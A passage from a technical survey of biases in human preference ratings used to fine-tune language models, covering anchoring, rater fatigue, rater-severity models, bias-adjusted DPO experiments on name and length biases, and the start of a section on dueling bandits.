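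A brief literature search found no experiment that models position effects in human labels during fine-tuning and measures the gain. The gain is likely to be small when the answers were shown in random order and the position effect is as weak as in *PRISM-X*. It could be larger for existing data in which some models' answers appeared more often in one position, provided that the positions were recorded and each model's answers appeared in both.

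## Anchoring and other effects of the rating session

A rater may judge dozens of pairs in one sitting. By the last pair, the rater has read many other answers, may have seen a machine's suggestions, and is probably tired. These experiences can affect votes in four ways:

- An earlier item pulls the next judgment toward it or pushes it away.
- The other response in the pair changes how good a response looks.
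- A machine's suggested answer pulls the rater's answer toward it.
- The rater's standards or attention drift over the session.

Psychologists call the pull toward something seen earlier anchoring, whether it comes from an earlier item or a suggested answer.

### Scores that depend on earlier items

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed that after several very subjective texts in a row, the next text seemed more objective and got a lower score. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) models this kind of effect for judges who score items one at a time and can't revise earlier scores, as in figure skating. The first skater is hard to score because the judge doesn't yet know how good the others are.

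The model assumes that the judge scores each item by its rank among the items so far. If item number $t$ has rank $r_t$ among the first $t$ items, where rank 1 is the worst, its score is

$$y_t=\frac{r_t}{t+1}+\text{noise}.$$

The first item gets a score of about 1/2, however good it is. The second gets about 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. After many items, the scores approach true percentiles. Wang and Pananjady prove that if all orders are equally likely, this way of scoring minimises the expected squared error in predicting the items' final ranks, so even a careful judge can produce biased scores.

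Suppose five items arrive with true ranks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2 (5 is best). Without noise, their scores are 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33. The last item is better than the first but scores lower, because three better items came in between.

The correction turns each score back into a rank. For the $t$-th item, the algorithm finds the whole number $r$ from 1 to $t$ for which $r/(t+1)$ is closest to the score, then inserts the item at that place in the ranking so far. The last item's score of 0.33 is 2/6, so the algorithm places it second from the bottom, which is correct. Noise changes this placement only if it exceeds 1/12, half the distance between neighbouring scores.

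Wang and Pananjady also prove a guarantee for longer sequences. If the items arrive in random order and the noise never exceeds $\delta$, the algorithm misplaces items on average by at most a constant times $\delta$, as a fraction of the list's length. With small noise and a long enough list, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Ranking by raw scores misplaces the first item to arrive by a fixed fraction of the list on average, even with very little noise, because that item's score is always near 1/2.

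To test the model, the researchers showed online workers circles one at a time and asked them to rate each circle's size relative to the whole sequence on a ten-step scale. In one group, 25 workers saw five large circles and then the same five in a new order. Their average score fell from 7.94 the first time to 6.78 the second.

The correction had mixed results on such data. Workers already had some idea of how large a circle on a screen could be, so the researchers added $n_0$ imaginary earlier items to the model, which makes the denominator $n_0+t+1$. A larger $n_0$ means a smaller correction. When 240 workers scored five circles in every possible order, the raw scores ranked the circles well and the algorithm over-corrected, especially with a small $n_0$. On sequences of ten circles, the algorithm beat the raw scores with $n_0=5$ or $10$ but did badly with $n_0=0$. The researchers could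 see which value worked because they knew the true sizes, but a developer collecting opinions usually can't. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the corrected ranking to prompt further checks rather than to replace the scores.

### What changes when raters compare

The algorithm applies to items scored one at a time. It can't be used on votes between two responses, because a vote contains no score to turn into a rank, but voting removes much of the problem. If earlier items raise the rater's opinion of both responses by the same amount $h$, the log-odds that the rater prefers A are $(s_A+h)-(s_B+h)=s_A-s_B$, so $h$ cancels.

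Another of Wang and Pananjady's experiments is a rough test of whether order also affects direct comparisons. Fifty workers scored circles, numbered here from smallest to largest, in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2. They then said from memory whether the first or the last was larger. Only 10 had given the last circle the higher score, but 25 answered the direct question correctly. Another fifty workers saw the first and last circles swapped, and 47 of them answered correctly. If poor memory had caused only random errors, the two groups should have done about equally well. The large circles in the middle therefore seem to have made the last one look smaller even in a direct comparison, although workers may also have relied on the scores they had just given. The circles were easy to tell apart side by side, which is how raters usually see two chatbot responses.

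Earlier items can still matter if they change how the rater feels about an attribute that only one response has. For example, a rater who has just read several rambling answers may lose patience with length, so their length bias changes during the session. If tasks come in random order, these changes don't favour any particular prompt or chatbot, but the average bias over the session remains.

Comparisons can still be biased if a developer derives them from scores given at different points in a session, because the errors in the scores carry over. A graded vote such as "slightly better" is also a score, and a rater may see the same gap in quality as slight after judging several lopsided pairs. The insertion algorithm could in principle rank these gaps, but Wang and Pananjady didn't test it on them.

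### The other response in the pair

*SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that extracts a requested sound, such as a barking dog, from a recording. To evaluate it, raters heard the outputs of two models, scored each from 1 to 5 and chose the one they preferred. An output received lower scores when it was paired with a better one, though the paper doesn't report how much lower.

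Hearing the outputs together made differences easier to measure, with confidence intervals for score differences up to 20% narrower than when raters heard one output at a time. Also asking raters which output they preferred widened the average score gap by about 0.15 points. Shi and colleagues therefore rely on win rates and score differences more than on average scores.

Contrast does less harm to votes, because making the worse response look worse doesn't change the winner. Suppose contrast stretches every quality gap by a factor of 1.2. The reward model then learns rewards that are 1.2 times too large, and a penalty strength of 0.12 produces the same policy that 0.1 would have with the correct rewards. Contrast becomes a bias if it stretches some differences more than others. For example, seeing two answers together might make their lengths easier to compare than their accuracy.

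### A machine's suggested answer

Correcting a machine's labels is often faster than labeling from scratch, but the machine's answers can influence the people correcting them. Berzak, Huang and colleagues measured this influence in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), using parsers, which are programs that mark the grammatical links between words. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from English learners' essays. For each sentence, one student annotated the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two others corrected the outputs of two parsers, Turbo and RBG. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a parser had produced the annotations.

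The researchers then used each set of corrected annotations as the answer key for both parsers. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser gave the same link and label as the key.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed human annotations | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers did equally well against the human annotations, but each won when the answer key came from its own output.

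The parsers might have deserved higher scores if they had helped people avoid mistakes. To check, for each sentence the remaining student ranked the conflicting annotations without knowing their source. These judges preferred the human-based version in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of annotation. They preferred it in 74% to 85% of cases where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, but in only 52% to 58% where both parsers had given the same answer, so some of those shared answers may have been reasonable alternatives.

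In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers labeled the themes in quotations from community conversations. Workers who saw a language model's suggested labels often adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. The model's measured performance also rose when it was scored against these workers' labels. The suggestions made workers more confident but didn't save them time.

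Neither study asked people to choose between chatbot responses, but a developer could create the same problem by showing raters an AI judge's verdict before they vote. Suppose two responses are equally good, and raters working alone pick the longer one 50% of the time. The judge picks it 80% of the time, and raters adopt the judge's verdict 30% of the time. The longer response then wins 59% of the votes, a bias of 0.36 in log-odds. The judge's agreement with the raters also rises from 50% to 65%, although the judge has not improved.

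### What raters believe about the model

Raters' votes can also depend on what they think the model is capable of. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in every video, but in each pair it drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither.

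People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving ($p=0.015$, Cliff's delta = 0.31). In random pairs with one person from each of these groups, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The analysis used 46 from each group and included only votes that participants were extremely confident about, so the effect on ordinary votes could be different.

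Preferring a cautious route can be reasonable, because a fast one is dangerous for a car that drives badly, but it becomes a problem when the rater is wrong about how well the car drives. Dandekar and colleagues examined this in a simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs. An agent that moved at random half the time earned an average of −7.36 after training on labels based on its actual level of control, compared with −8.45 for labels based on perfect control. But when the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, it did better with labels based on perfect control than with accurate ones, earning 3.11 instead of 1.47.

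These beliefs probably matter less for a finished chatbot answer, because the rater doesn't have to guess what the model will do next. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that most preference training for language models treats a response as a single decision, which removes many of the differences between theories of how people choose. Beliefs could matter more for agents that carry out long tasks. The same paper deliberately influences raters by training them or rewording the question, so that their votes better fit the preference model used in learning. Rewording had a significant effect only in some settings.

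### Drift over a session

Tired raters may stop reading carefully. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. The trend was clear for two annotators, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where those two produced the most long runs. This looks like fatigue, although a batch of similar texts could also produce longer runs.

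Comparisons offer a clearer check when a coin toss decides which response goes on the left. An attentive rater's left and right votes then also behave like coin tosses, so runs of votes for the same side average two in length. Much longer runs suggest that the rater is clicking one side. This check wouldn't catch a tired rater who starts picking the longer response, because the longer response is also placed at random.

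Hidden repeats can reveal other kinds of drift. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether examples of antithesis, a rhetorical device, were annoying. On 80 repeated items, one annotator gave the same label again 61 times and the other 67 times. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which shows no drift in either direction. But with only seven changes, even a six-to-one split wouldn't have been statistically significant. The second annotator called 5.6% of the 2026 examples annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on a different day. Because the items came in random order, such changes affect all groups of texts about equally, so they distort comparisons between groups less than the overall rates.

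### Psychological strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain makes raters favour immediate emotional validation. They expect strained raters to prefer that advice come late, if at all. The strain might come from distressing prompts in the preference work itself, or from other jobs such as content moderation. In their example, a fifth of votes shift by 15 points, which moves the total by 3 points however many raters vote. The shift should be close to zero on neutral prompts, so an overall average could hide it. If the 3-point shift occurs only on prompts about distress, and these make up 5% of all prompts, the overall shift is 0.15 points.

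No one has tested this mechanism on raters, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. The proposed audit instead tests models on 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times, and software measures features such as how early the answer validates the user's feelings and how often it suggests a next step. If the hypothesis is right, answers should show strong, early validation only on distressing prompts, whereas general training for warmth should make answers warmer on all prompts.

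A planned pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons for one stage, so the pilot can test the measurements but can't show that strain in human raters caused a difference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that showing a causal effect would require raters' work histories or a controlled experiment.

Randomizing task order would provide a simple experiment, because chance would decide which prompts a rater had just seen. Suppose raters choose the more validating response 60% of the time after a distressing prompt and 55% of the time after a neutral one. Recent exposure has then added about 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing that response. The experiment would measure only the short-term effect, and it wouldn't show which of the two rates better reflects quality.

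### Cheap remedies and their effect on fine-tuning

Developers can reduce or detect several of these effects with little effort by randomising the order of tasks separately for each rater, collecting each vote before showing any machine suggestion, and repeating some pairs without telling the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeated items and randomised presentation as checks on preference data. Repeating a pair can reveal drift, unlike a constant preference for length, because the rater's recent experience has changed between the two votes.

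There is very little evidence that these steps produce a better fine-tuned model. Berzak et al. and Schroeder et al. measured the quality of labels or the apparent accuracy of the machine that suggested them. Wang and Pananjady corrected rankings of circles, and Dandekar et al. trained policies on simulated labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) comes closer. It found that the way researchers collected labels affected the performance of models trained on them, but it didn't test order or fatigue effects.

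The effect of machine suggestions would be fairly simple to test directly. A developer could show an AI judge's verdicts to a random half of the raters, fine-tune one model on each half's votes, and ask new raters, who see no suggestions, to compare the two models' answers.

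## Modelling each rater's bias, from psychometrics to fine-tuning

Some raters are strict and others lenient, and the difference can persist from one session to the next. Psychometricians have long studied this problem in exams, where a candidate's grade shouldn't depend on which examiner reads the essay. Their models describe each rater with one or more numbers and estimate these together with the quality of the work. The approach also works for votes between two responses, although some differences between raters affect scores but not votes.

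### A severity for every rater

The many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989, describes ratings on an ordered scale such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". The log-odds that a rater gives one answer rather than the answer just below it are

$$s_n-d_i-a_j-t_m.$$

For ratings of hateful comments, $s_n$ is the hatefulness of comment $n$, $d_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$, $a_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $t_m$ is the threshold for answer $m$. A severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. If a rater with severity 0 picks the higher of two neighbouring answers 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5), a rater with severity 1 picks it 38% of the time.

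Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues fitted this model to 50,070 social media comments in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. Their 11,143 raters answered ten questions about each comment they judged, on subjects ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. A rater who gives low scores may be severe or may have received mild comments. To distinguish the two, Kennedy and colleagues had each rater judge 26 comments, six of them from a reference set that many others also judged, and assigned the rest so that the raters' comments overlapped. The estimated severities had a reliability of 94%, so estimation error accounted for about 6% of the variation among them.

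Under this model, two raters can disagree about every comment and both be consistent. Raters can also agree because they share a bias, so Kennedy and colleagues distinguish reliable ratings from unbiased ones. The model measures a rater's severity only relative to other raters. Subtracting 1 from every rater's severity and from every comment's score doesn't change the model's predictions, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the whole group is too severe.

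Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the model to evaluate nine language models as raters, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They held fixed the comment scores and question difficulties estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the language models' severities and answer thresholds. All nine were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

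They then let each model's severity vary with the group that a comment targeted. Of the 126 adjustments, one for each combination of nine models and 14 groups, 82 were statistically significant. For example, all nine models had a lower threshold for calling comments about Muslims hateful. These adjustments measure how the models differ from human raters, so they don't show which of the two is biased.

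### Which differences survive a comparison

A rater's constant severity lowers the scores of both responses in a comparison by the same amount, so it cancels, as do session effects that change the rater's opinion of both equally. A strict rater and a lenient one therefore vote the same way if they differ only in severity. But severity that varies with an attribute doesn't cancel when the two responses differ in that attribute. If a rater is 0.5 stricter with answers in informal English, a formal answer beats an equally good informal one 62% of the time. The extra strictness has no effect when both answers are informal.

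*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) questions several assumptions, including that a rater's severity is constant, that all raters are equally consistent, and that the order of the items doesn't matter. Its model gives each rater a separate bias for each person or item rated, lets the previous item influence the next rating, and lets the rater's ability to tell good from bad change over the session. Each rater's biases follow a bell curve centred on zero. A bias that all raters share can still end up in the item's score.

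### Reliability is a different problem from bias

Raters also differ in how reliably they pick the better response. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, multiply the quality gap by a reliability $\rho_k$ for each rater. With the logistic curve, the probability that rater $k$ prefers A is

$$\sigma\big(\rho_k(s_A-s_B)\big).$$

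If A is better by 0.4, a rater picks it 55% of the time with reliability 0.5, 60% with reliability 1, and 69% with reliability 2. Xie and colleagues prove that when raters differ in this way, estimating their reliabilities gives more precise quality scores in large samples than assuming they are all equal. The proof assumes that the formula is correct, which rules out systematic bias.

If raters share a bias, this method can give the most biased rater the most weight. Suppose all answers are equally good, most raters add 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer answer, and one rater adds 2. The fitted scores will be about 0.5 higher for longer answers. The last rater's votes then fit best when $\rho_k$ is about 4, so the most biased rater seems four times as reliable as the others.

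CrowdBT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013 in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, describes reliability as a probability $v_k$:

$$P_k(A\text{ beats }B)=v_k\,\sigma(s_A-s_B)+(1-v_k)\,\sigma(s_B-s_A).$$

A rater with $v_k=1$ follows the Bradley-Terry model, and one with $v_k=0$ reverses every preference. At $v_k=\tfrac12$, the probability is 50% whatever the scores are, so the rater's votes don't affect the ranking.

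If a rater always clicks left and responses are randomly assigned to sides, CrowdBT's reliability estimate $v_k$ ends up near $\tfrac12$, because the better response is on the left half the time. CrowdBT therefore treats the rater's votes as random. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* concludes that CrowdBT can't extract any information from biased answers, which is true of a rater who ignores the responses but too strong for one who only leans left. If one response is better by 0.5 and the rater adds 0.3 for the left side, the best-fitting $v_k$ is 0.99. If the rater adds 2, it is about 0.72, so CrowdBT still gives the votes some weight.

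CrowdBT gives each rater a single reliability, so it weights all of a rater's votes equally. But when a rater tends to choose the response on the left, a vote for the one on the right is stronger evidence of quality, because it goes against the rater's habit. To weight such votes more heavily, a model must include the attribute or position that the rater favours, as factorBT does for position.

### Shrinking uncertain estimates

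A separate bias for each rater is hard to estimate when some raters have cast only a few votes. Statisticians often handle this by shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimate toward the group average:

$$\text{shrunken estimate}=\omega_k\times\text{own estimate}+(1-\omega_k)\times\text{group average},\qquad \omega_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_k}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across raters, and $V_k$ is the sampling variance of rater $k$'s own estimate. Suppose length biases average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and one rater's own estimate is 0.8. If that estimate comes from about 30 votes on pairs of equally good responses, its standard error is also about 0.4, so the weight is one half and the shrunken estimate is 0.5. If it comes from about 470 such votes, the standard error is 0.1 and the shrunken estimate is 0.76.

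*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies shrinkage to reward models. It predicts each rater's scores by multiplying the reward by a slope and adding an offset, and shrinks both toward their averages. In a test on 1,394 raters from PRISM, the typical error on a 100-point scale was 25.5 points when all raters shared one slope and offset. Estimating them separately for each rater reduced that error by 7.0% without shrinkage and by 8.6% with it.

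Most of this gain disappears in comparisons. Shrunken offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, and shrunken slopes alone by 0.7%. But an offset is the rater's severity with its sign reversed, so it cancels when the rater compares two responses. A positive slope doesn't change which response has the higher score either. Accuracy at predicting the preferred response was 68.3% with or without the method, as Raj had proved it should be. On MultiPref, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, the error fell by only 0.5%. A formula that had predicted the gains on other datasets to within 0.2 points predicted an 18% reduction for MultiPref, because it assumes continuous scores with normally distributed errors.

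Shrinkage can make predictions worse for unusual raters. It improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and worsened them for 28.1%. Estimates for raters with few ratings move furthest toward the average, so if members of a minority group contribute less data, the method treats them more like the majority. It needs about five ratings per rater, and with only three it did worse than using the same line for everyone. Demographic averages would be a poor substitute for individual data. Of six traits, including age, education and politics, only gender had a clear relationship with raters' offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance.

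Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel the training pairs, which can change which response wins, and then trained new policies with DPO. This raised accuracy on pairs from people outside the training set by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. The 8.8-point gain comes from a single training run.

### A bias term inside DPO

BARP, a 2024 method for ranking items such as job applicants, adds a bias to the Bradley-Terry model in the same way as the earlier length example. Rater $k$ adds $\theta_k$ to the score of each item with a declared attribute ($\delta=1$) and nothing to the others ($\delta=0$). BARP estimates the scores and biases by maximum likelihood. In simulations with biases spread evenly between −5 and 5, its estimates had a mean squared error below 0.3. But these biases average about zero, so the simulations don't cover the hard case, in which all raters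 share a bias.

Ferrara and colleagues moved this model into fine-tuning in September 2026. Let $u$ be the winner's DPO score, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, minus the loser's. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), adds a bias term to this gap and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(u+b_k\big),\qquad b_k=\theta_k\big(\delta(y_w)-\delta(y_l)\big).$$

Training adjusts the policy and the biases together, but the finished chatbot uses only the policy. If every $\theta_k$ is zero, the loss is the same as DPO's.

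The bias term works by changing how much the policy learns from each vote. In DPO, each vote pushes the policy toward the winner and away from the loser with a weight of $\sigma(-u)$. In BA-DPO, the weight is $\sigma(-u-b_k)$. Suppose a rater compares two equally good answers and adds 1 to the log-odds of the long one. At the start of training $u=0$. If the bias term has already reached 1, the weights are:

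| Vote | How often it occurs | Weight in DPO | Weight in BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long answer wins | 73.1% | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| The short answer wins | 26.9% | 0.5 | 0.731 |

In DPO, the long answer gets an average push of $0.731\times0.5-0.269\times0.5=0.23$. In BA-DPO, the votes for the long and short answers cancel exactly, so the policy learns no preference for length. A vote against the rater's bias counts 2.7 times as much as a vote that agrees with it, a distinction CrowdBT does not make. When the two answers have the same attribute, $b_k=0$ and the vote has the same weight as in DPO.

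If length also had a real value of 0.4, the rater would pick the long answer 80.2% of the time. A shared bias and real quality affect the votes in the same way, so the bias term could rise past 1 to 1.4 and absorb the real value too. How the total divides between the policy and the bias term depends on training. Both start at zero, and Ferrara and colleagues give the bias term its own, much higher learning rate so that it absorbs most of the shared preference before the policy does.

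This balance can fail. In a test with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, BA-DPO removed 93% and 84% of DPO's shifts toward two attributes. When the policy's learning rate was four times as high, it removed only 72% and 55%. The learned bias was almost the same in both runs (0.68 and 0.67), so checking it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Why the shared bias matters most

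A policy receives the prompt but no information about who will judge the response. Suppose one rater adds 1.6 for length and another adds 0.4. Their shared bias is 1.0, and the rater-specific parts are 0.6 and −0.6. The policy can learn to prefer long answers in general, but it can't prefer them more for the first rater than for the second. A bias term therefore has to capture the shared bias to keep this preference out of the policy.

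A developer can set up the bias term in three ways:

- One bias for everyone, which requires no record of who cast each vote.
- A shared average plus a deviation for each rater.
- A completely separate bias for each rater.

The first two produced almost identical policies. The third can describe the same biases as the second but worked badly, because each rater's bias is fitted only to that rater's votes. If $m$ raters cast equal numbers of votes, ordinary gradient descent moves the average of separate biases $m$ times more slowly than a single shared parameter. Adam, the optimiser used in the experiments, reduces this slowdown. Ferrara and colleagues estimate that, for the 227 raters in MultiPref, the slowdown falls from a factor of 227 to about 3.5.

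On MultiPref, separate biases still adjusted too slowly. They removed only 17% of the length that DPO added, because the policy had already learned much of the preference for length. Assigning votes to raters at random removed 16%, so knowing who cast each vote made little difference. The useful correction here was a single number per attribute, shared by all raters, even though individual differences are central to psychometrics.

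### A test with planted biases

To test BA-DPO on known biases, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to many answers in 7,177 pairs from UltraFeedback. The first names came from published lists and suggested that the writer was a woman or a man, and Black or white. Each pair received four votes from a pool of 60 simulated raters. On average, the raters' biases added about 1 to the log-odds of choosing an answer if it had a woman's name, and about 1 if it had a Black-coded name. The raters broadly agreed about gender, but one group of 20 leaned against Black-coded names.

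The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models, with a penalty strength of 0.1. They then asked each model to sign its answers and measured the total probability it gave to each kind of name.

| Training | Women's names, 0.5B | Black-coded names, 0.5B | Women's names, 8B | Black-coded names, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.8% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
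| DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| BA-DPO, one bias for everyone | 54.9% | 60.8% | 49.2% | 55.5% |
| BA-DPO, average plus deviations | 54.2% | 59.5% | 49.1% | 55.2% |
| Group-DRO | 92.7% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 90.4% |

BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO caused. It stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did, and the answers showed no loss of quality when a reward model scored them without their signatures. Results for a third model, Mistral 7B, were similar.

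Group-DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group of raters the policy currently fits worst, removed only 4–18% of the bias. Reweighting groups can't remove a preference they all share. EM-DPO, which trains separate policies for different types of rater and then mixes them, removed 9% of the shift toward women's names and 61% of the shift toward Black-coded names. The 61% reduction came from mixing in a policy with the opposite bias, and it varied widely between runs. EM-DPO didn't find the three planted groups, since it assigned 54–58 of the 60 raters to one type.

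These percentages make Group-DRO look weaker than it was, because a probability near 100% hardly moves even when the underlying preference changes a lot. On the log-odds scale, Group-DRO removed about 23% and 42% of the two shifts in the smaller model, compared with 8% and 11% on the probability scale. BA-DPO with one bias for everyone was still much better, removing 94% and 92% on the log-odds scale.

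The correction also looks less complete in the text that the smaller model wrote. At ordinary sampling settings, 79% of the reference policy's signatures had Black-coded names, compared with 100% for DPO and 91% for BA-DPO. BA-DPO therefore removed less than half of the increase that a user would see. These settings discard unlikely tokens at each step, and many Black-coded names survived because they share opening syllables such as "La" and "Ta". The researchers measured probabilities to avoid this distortion, but it would still affect users.

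The rater-specific deviations hardly changed the policy, but they correlated strongly with the planted biases (0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race). On new pairs whose names differed in race coding, they correctly predicted 75.2% of votes by the smaller model's raters, as accurately as the true biases did. When all raters were assumed to share one bias, predictions for the group that leaned against Black-coded names were no better than chance. A developer could use such estimates to find biased raters during data collection, though Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating the estimates as personal data.

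Because raters disagree, their shared bias also differs from the tilt in their combined votes. The planted race biases averaged 1.13, but on pairs that differed only in the name, the Black-coded name won with log-odds of 0.70. Strongly biased raters can't vote for a name more than 100% of the time, so raters who lean the other way have a large effect on the total. BA-DPO's single bias settled at 0.62–0.68, close to the log-odds of the votes.

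The simulated votes came from the same formula that BA-DPO fits, with biases that stayed constant. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. This was not guaranteed, because a network trained on a limited number of votes could fail even then. The experiment doesn't show that people follow the formula.

BA-DPO also requires researchers to specify which attributes to correct. When the researchers declared gender but not race, the policy gave Black-coded names 98.6% of the probability. It also gave women's names 83.6%, so the method removed only 28% of the shift in gender, the declared attribute. The policy had concentrated probability on Black women's names, which brought the gender preference back along with the race preference.

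### A test with real raters

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts from a pool of 227 raters. Unlike most public datasets, it records who cast each vote. Ferrara and colleagues removed ties, which left 30,847 votes. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer answer won 73% of the votes, or 0.99 in log-odds.

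They compared the average length of each model's answers in tokens and used new votes to look for a remaining bias. If a policy has learned the raters' preference for length, its DPO scores should predict votes more accurately on pairs that differ clearly in length than on other pairs. The table shows this difference in accuracy in percentage points.

| Training | Tokens, 0.5B | Accuracy gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Accuracy gap, 8B |
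|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for everyone | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, average plus deviations | 335 | 0.1 | 347 | 4.6 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 12.2 | 381 | 9.7 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length DPO added and most of the accuracy gap in the smaller model. R-DPO and SamPO are designed specifically to correct for length. R-DPO removed 77–89% of the added length, but its accuracy gap became negative, which the researchers interpret as a new bias toward short answers. They had already weakened its penalty to a quarter of the published strength, because at full strength the answers shrank to 138 tokens. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, clearly so in the smaller model. Group-DRO made little difference.

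A policy can have a gap of zero without having learned the right preference. In an earlier set of runs with the 0.5B model, DPO predicted votes correctly 64.0% of the time when the lengths differed clearly and 52.1% of the time otherwise. BA-DPO with one bias for everyone nearly closed the gap, at 52.6% and 51.6%, because both figures were close to chance. Most of DPO's ability to predict votes had come from length, so removing the length preference left a policy that had learned little else about what these raters liked.

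There is no correct length to compare the answers with, so the remaining increase could be residual bias or useful detail. Some of it may also come from the definition of "long", which excludes an answer with 1.4 times as many words as its rival. The policy could still learn a preference for length from such pairs. The reward model used to judge quality can't show whether the extra length is useful, because its scores for the 8B models rose with answer length, from 4.9 for the reference policy to 6.7 for SamPO. BA-DPO scored lower than DPO, 6.1 against 6.5, but this may reflect only its shorter answers.

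The reference policy may already have been biased toward length. Before preference training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the answers that most raters had chosen, which were more often the long ones. In the planted experiment, they avoided this problem by giving the answers new signatures at random, but they couldn't do the same for length. They measured only the length that DPO added afterwards, so removing 100% of it would still leave any bias from the initial fine-tuning.

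They also tested Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, on the same votes. Raters favoured formatted answers about as strongly as long ones, with log-odds of 0.98, but DPO barely changed how often the models used Markdown, so the raters' preference was a poor guide to how much formatting the finished models used. DPO did create an accuracy gap of about 7 points in both models. BA-DPO removed almost all of it in the smaller model and half in the larger one.

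### Repairing a policy that is already biased

A developer with a biased policy can also correct it without collecting more votes. Ferrara and colleagues took the DPO policies from the signature experiment and had them answer about 3,000 new prompts. They turned each signed answer into pairs that differed only in the gender or race coding of the name, and trained on every pair twice, with each version winning once. The loss for the two orders is

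$$-\log\sigma(u+b)-\log\sigma(-u-b),$$

where $b$ is a fixed number chosen by the developer. Without $b$, the two orders would cancel and the policy would stay where it was. With $b$, the loss is smallest when $u=-b$, so training shifts the policy's preference by a chosen amount in the chosen direction.

The formula's offset for a 50% target should have balanced the names exactly, but after 1,000 training steps women's names were still at 74% and Black-coded names at 75%. The researchers measured the shortfall in one policy and increased the offset to compensate. With the larger offsets, women's names averaged 50% and Black-coded names 47% over three policies, down from 96% and 99%, and the judged quality of the answers hardly changed. The method needs no raters, but it requires a target that people can defend and an attribute that a developer can change without affecting the rest of the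 answer.

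## Dueling bandits under biased feedback

A dueling bandit uses the votes it has so far to choose which comparison to request next, rather than learning from a finished set of votes. In each round, it picks two options and sees only which one wins. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler has to divide time between unfamiliar machines and the one that has paid best so far. A company could use a dueling bandit to choose among several versions of a chatbot while customers are using them, so that few customers get poor answers.

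### Regret and the best option

Suppose one option beats every other option more than half the time. Researchers call it the Condorcet winner. The gap $\Delta_i$ of option $i$ is the probability that the Condorcet winner beats it, minus one half. If the learner picks options $u_t$ and $v_t$ in round $t$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\Delta_{u_t}+\Delta_{v_t}\big).$$

If the best chatbot beats another one 60% of the time, each appearance of the worse chatbot adds 0.1 to the regret. Comparing the two for 1,000 rounds therefore adds 100. The learner may pick the best chatbot for both slots, which adds no regret but gives it no new information. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so its average regret per round falls toward zero.

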